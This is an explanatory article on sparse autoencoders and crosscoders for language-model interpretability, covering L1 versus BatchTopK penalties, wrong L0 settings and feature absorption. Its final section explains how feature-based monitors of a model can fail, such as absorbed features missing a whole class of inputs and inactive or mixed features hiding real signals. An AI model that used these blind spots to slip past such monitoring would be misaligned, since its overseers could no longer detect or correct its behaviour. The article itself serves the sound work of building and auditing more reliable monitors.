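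The penalty also doesn't favor describing a shared concept with a single feature. At strength 1, one feature with two directions of length 1 has a penalty of 2, and so do two features with one such direction each. An L0 count would be 1 in the first case and 2 in the second. With L1, a crosscoder can therefore split a shared concept into a "chat-only" feature and a "base-only" one without increasing the penalty. Minder and colleagues found such pairs with identical directions.

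Researchers trained an L1 crosscoder and a BatchTopK crosscoder on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, each with about 100 active features per input. The L1 crosscoder had 3,176 "chat-only" features. The researchers measured how well each of these features could account for the base model's activations and found that most weren't specific to the chat model, while most of the BatchTopK crosscoder's smaller set of chat-only features were.

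To see which features mattered for behavior, they added features to the base model's activations and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. With the BatchTopK crosscoder, the half of the features that looked most chat-specific reduced the KL divergence from the real chat model's output by 50 percent near the start of responses, compared with 6 percent for the other half. With the L1 crosscoder, the features that looked most chat-specific reduced it no more than the others. Adding all the features reduced the divergence by 78 percent with either crosscoder. The L1 crosscoder had therefore captured as much of the difference between the models, but its direction lengths did not reliably show which features were responsible for it.

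In this case, replacing L1 fixed most of the problem. The BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only features were also easier to interpret. Several respond to different kinds of harmful requests, and one responds to false statements by the user. The main experiments covered only the middle layer of a small model, although similar effects appeared in two chat models from the Llama 3 family.

### Too few active features

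Chanin and Garriga-Alonso show that an autoencoder without an L1 penalty can still learn the wrong features if its L0 is wrong. They generated artificial activations from 50 known concepts, with an average of 11 present in each activation, and trained BatchTopK autoencoders with L0 set to 5, 11 and 18. At 11, the autoencoder learned the true concepts exactly. At 18, many features were still correct but others mixed several concepts. At 5, every feature was affected, especially those for common concepts.

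The trained autoencoder had the wrong features but a lower reconstruction error. With L0 at 5, its error was 2.73, while an autoencoder built from the true concepts and also limited to five active features had an error of 4.88. Researchers usually compare autoencoders by how well they reconstruct activations at a given L0, and by that measure they would have rejected the correct one.

A small example from the paper shows why. Suppose the first of two concepts is present alone in 40 percent of inputs, both are present in another 40 percent, and neither is present in the rest. Their directions are at right angles, each has a strength of 1 when present, and only one feature may be active at a time. A feature that matches the first concept exactly misses the second whenever both are present, so its average squared error is 0.4. A feature that mixes the two in a ratio of 60 to 40 has an error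 of 0.308 when the first concept is alone and 0.077 when both are present, so its average error is lower, at 0.154.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that, if L0 is too low, the correct features aren't even a local minimum of the error. The proof implies that features will mix concepts whenever an active concept has to be left out, but in their experiments uncorrelated concepts didn't mix. This may be because the trained autoencoders had an offset that can absorb average activity, which the proof leaves out. Features did include positive amounts of other concepts that often appeared with their own, and negative amounts of those that rarely did. A feature for French poetry might include a negative amount of "Harry Potter" because the two seldom occur together.

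If L0 starts too low, raising it later may not correct the features. When the researchers began training with an L0 of 2 and raised it to the correct value of 11, many features stayed wrong. When they started at 20 and lowered it, the features were correct.

Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, so the researchers measured how similar the features' directions were to one another. In the artificial data, average similarity was lowest at the true L0. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200, and classifiers built from a few features also worked best near that value. Most of the public autoencoders they checked had an L0 below 100, so many researchers may be using tools that are too sparse.

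The figure of 200 is only a rough guide. For one layer of Gemma-2-2B, similarity barely changed over a wide range of L0 values, and the right setting also depends on the number of features. At an L0 of 750, some features seemed to be active too often and others not often enough, so a single setting may not suit them all. This could explain why JumpReLU, which has a separate threshold for each feature, did better than BatchTopK at high L0.

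### When a specific feature replaces a general one

In the example with two concepts, the second never appears without the first, which allows an even better solution than mixing them 60 to 40. One feature can represent the first concept alone and another both together. The reconstruction is then perfect with one active feature, but the first feature is inactive whenever the second concept is present.

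Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, call this feature absorption, which happens when one concept implies another, as "short" implies "starts with S". In their toy experiment, a general concept was present in 25 percent of inputs and a specific one in 5 percent, always together with the general one. An L1 autoencoder learned a general feature that was inactive whenever the specific concept was present, so it missed a fifth of the inputs that contained the general concept.

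Absorption lowers both L1 and L0. If the two directions are at right angles and each concept has a strength of 1, separate features have an L1 and an L0 of 2. A single feature for the sum has an L1 of √2, or about 1.41, and an L0 of 1. So replacing L1 with a better measure of sparsity doesn't remove the incentive for absorption.

The researchers found the same pattern in Gemma-2-2B. One feature seemed to detect tokens that start with S, but on "short" it was inactive and a feature for that word was active instead. When they switched off the "short" feature, the model became much worse at identifying the first letter. Switching it off had no significant effect if they had first removed the part of its direction that represented "starts with S". The "short" feature therefore carried the first-letter information that the general feature appeared to represent.

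Absorption occurred in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of JumpReLU autoencoders and smaller numbers of L1 and TopK ones. It was more common in wider or sparser autoencoders, but changing the width or sparsity didn't eliminate it. Their measure probably understates the problem because it counts only cases in which the general feature is completely inactive and one other feature clearly takes its place. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, extends the measure to partial absorption and to cases where several features together replace the general one.

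Raising L0 isn't a simple remedy, because autoencoders with a high L0 tended to have first-letter features that were active on too many other tokens. The cleanest first-letter features came from autoencoders with an L0 of about 25 to 100, depending on the layer, well below the 200 that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso later estimated for the same model. First letters are one type of concept, and the later estimate draws on more than 100 classification tasks, so the best L0 may depend on what the user wants to detect.

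### Using features to monitor a model

A monitor might raise an alarm when a feature labeled "fraud" exceeds some strength. Shrinkage matters least, since the developers can lower the threshold. But if L1 has reduced a weak sign of fraud to zero, no threshold can distinguish it from no sign at all. If the feature mixes fraud with a related concept, that concept can cause false alarms, and a negative component can hide real fraud.

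Absorption is more worrying because the misses aren't random. *SAEBench* describes a "starts with S" feature that might be active on 95 percent of the tokens that start with S and fail on an arbitrary 5 percent. If a fraud feature failed in the same way on fake invoices because those had their own feature, a test with varied examples would show 95 percent detection, but the fraud feature would miss everything from someone who sent only fake invoices.

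A feature can also match a concept's direction without being active when the concept is present. In Bal's toy model, a well-trained TopK autoencoder had a closely matching direction for all 22 concepts. Two of these matches were nearly perfect, yet the features were never active in 500 inputs that contained the concept. The toy model represented some pairs of concepts as opposite directions, and the autoencoder learned one feature for each of these pairs. A feature's strength can't be negative, so the feature responded to only one of the two concepts. Researchers could still use it to push the model toward the other concept by setting its strength to a negative value by hand. A test of whether a feature can steer a model therefore doesn't show whether it can be used to monitor one.

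It isn't clear how common this is. Bal found that 17 of the 22 matched features in a poor autoencoder were never active when they should have been, but only one of those 17 had passed a standard similarity test. The abstract incorrectly describes the resulting figure, "up to 77 percent", as a share of the features that passed. In a second run, 3 of the 18 features that passed were inactive, as was 1 of 7 in a small check on GPT-2. Checking whether a feature is active takes little compute, since it only requires running the autoencoder on examples that contain the concept.

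Developers who have such examples can also train a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations directly. In the first-letter experiments, none of the autoencoders matched the probe's accuracy. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cite two 2025 studies that also found autoencoders did worse than methods trained on labels. Probes can detect only what someone has labeled, so autoencoders may be more useful for discovering concepts than for monitoring known ones.

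Even without absorption, an inactive feature is weak evidence that a concept is absent, because the autoencoder's reconstruction leaves out some of the model's activity. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations in one layer with their largest autoencoder's reconstruction, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

Bal recommends using features only to select outputs for closer review, alongside filters that check the outputs themselves, and never as the sole trigger for an automatic action. Bal also advises repeating the tests whenever developers retrain the autoencoder. The audit's results support repeating them. With the poor autoencoder's settings, about 11 percent of concepts had a matching feature in the first set of runs, and 82 percent did in the later set.
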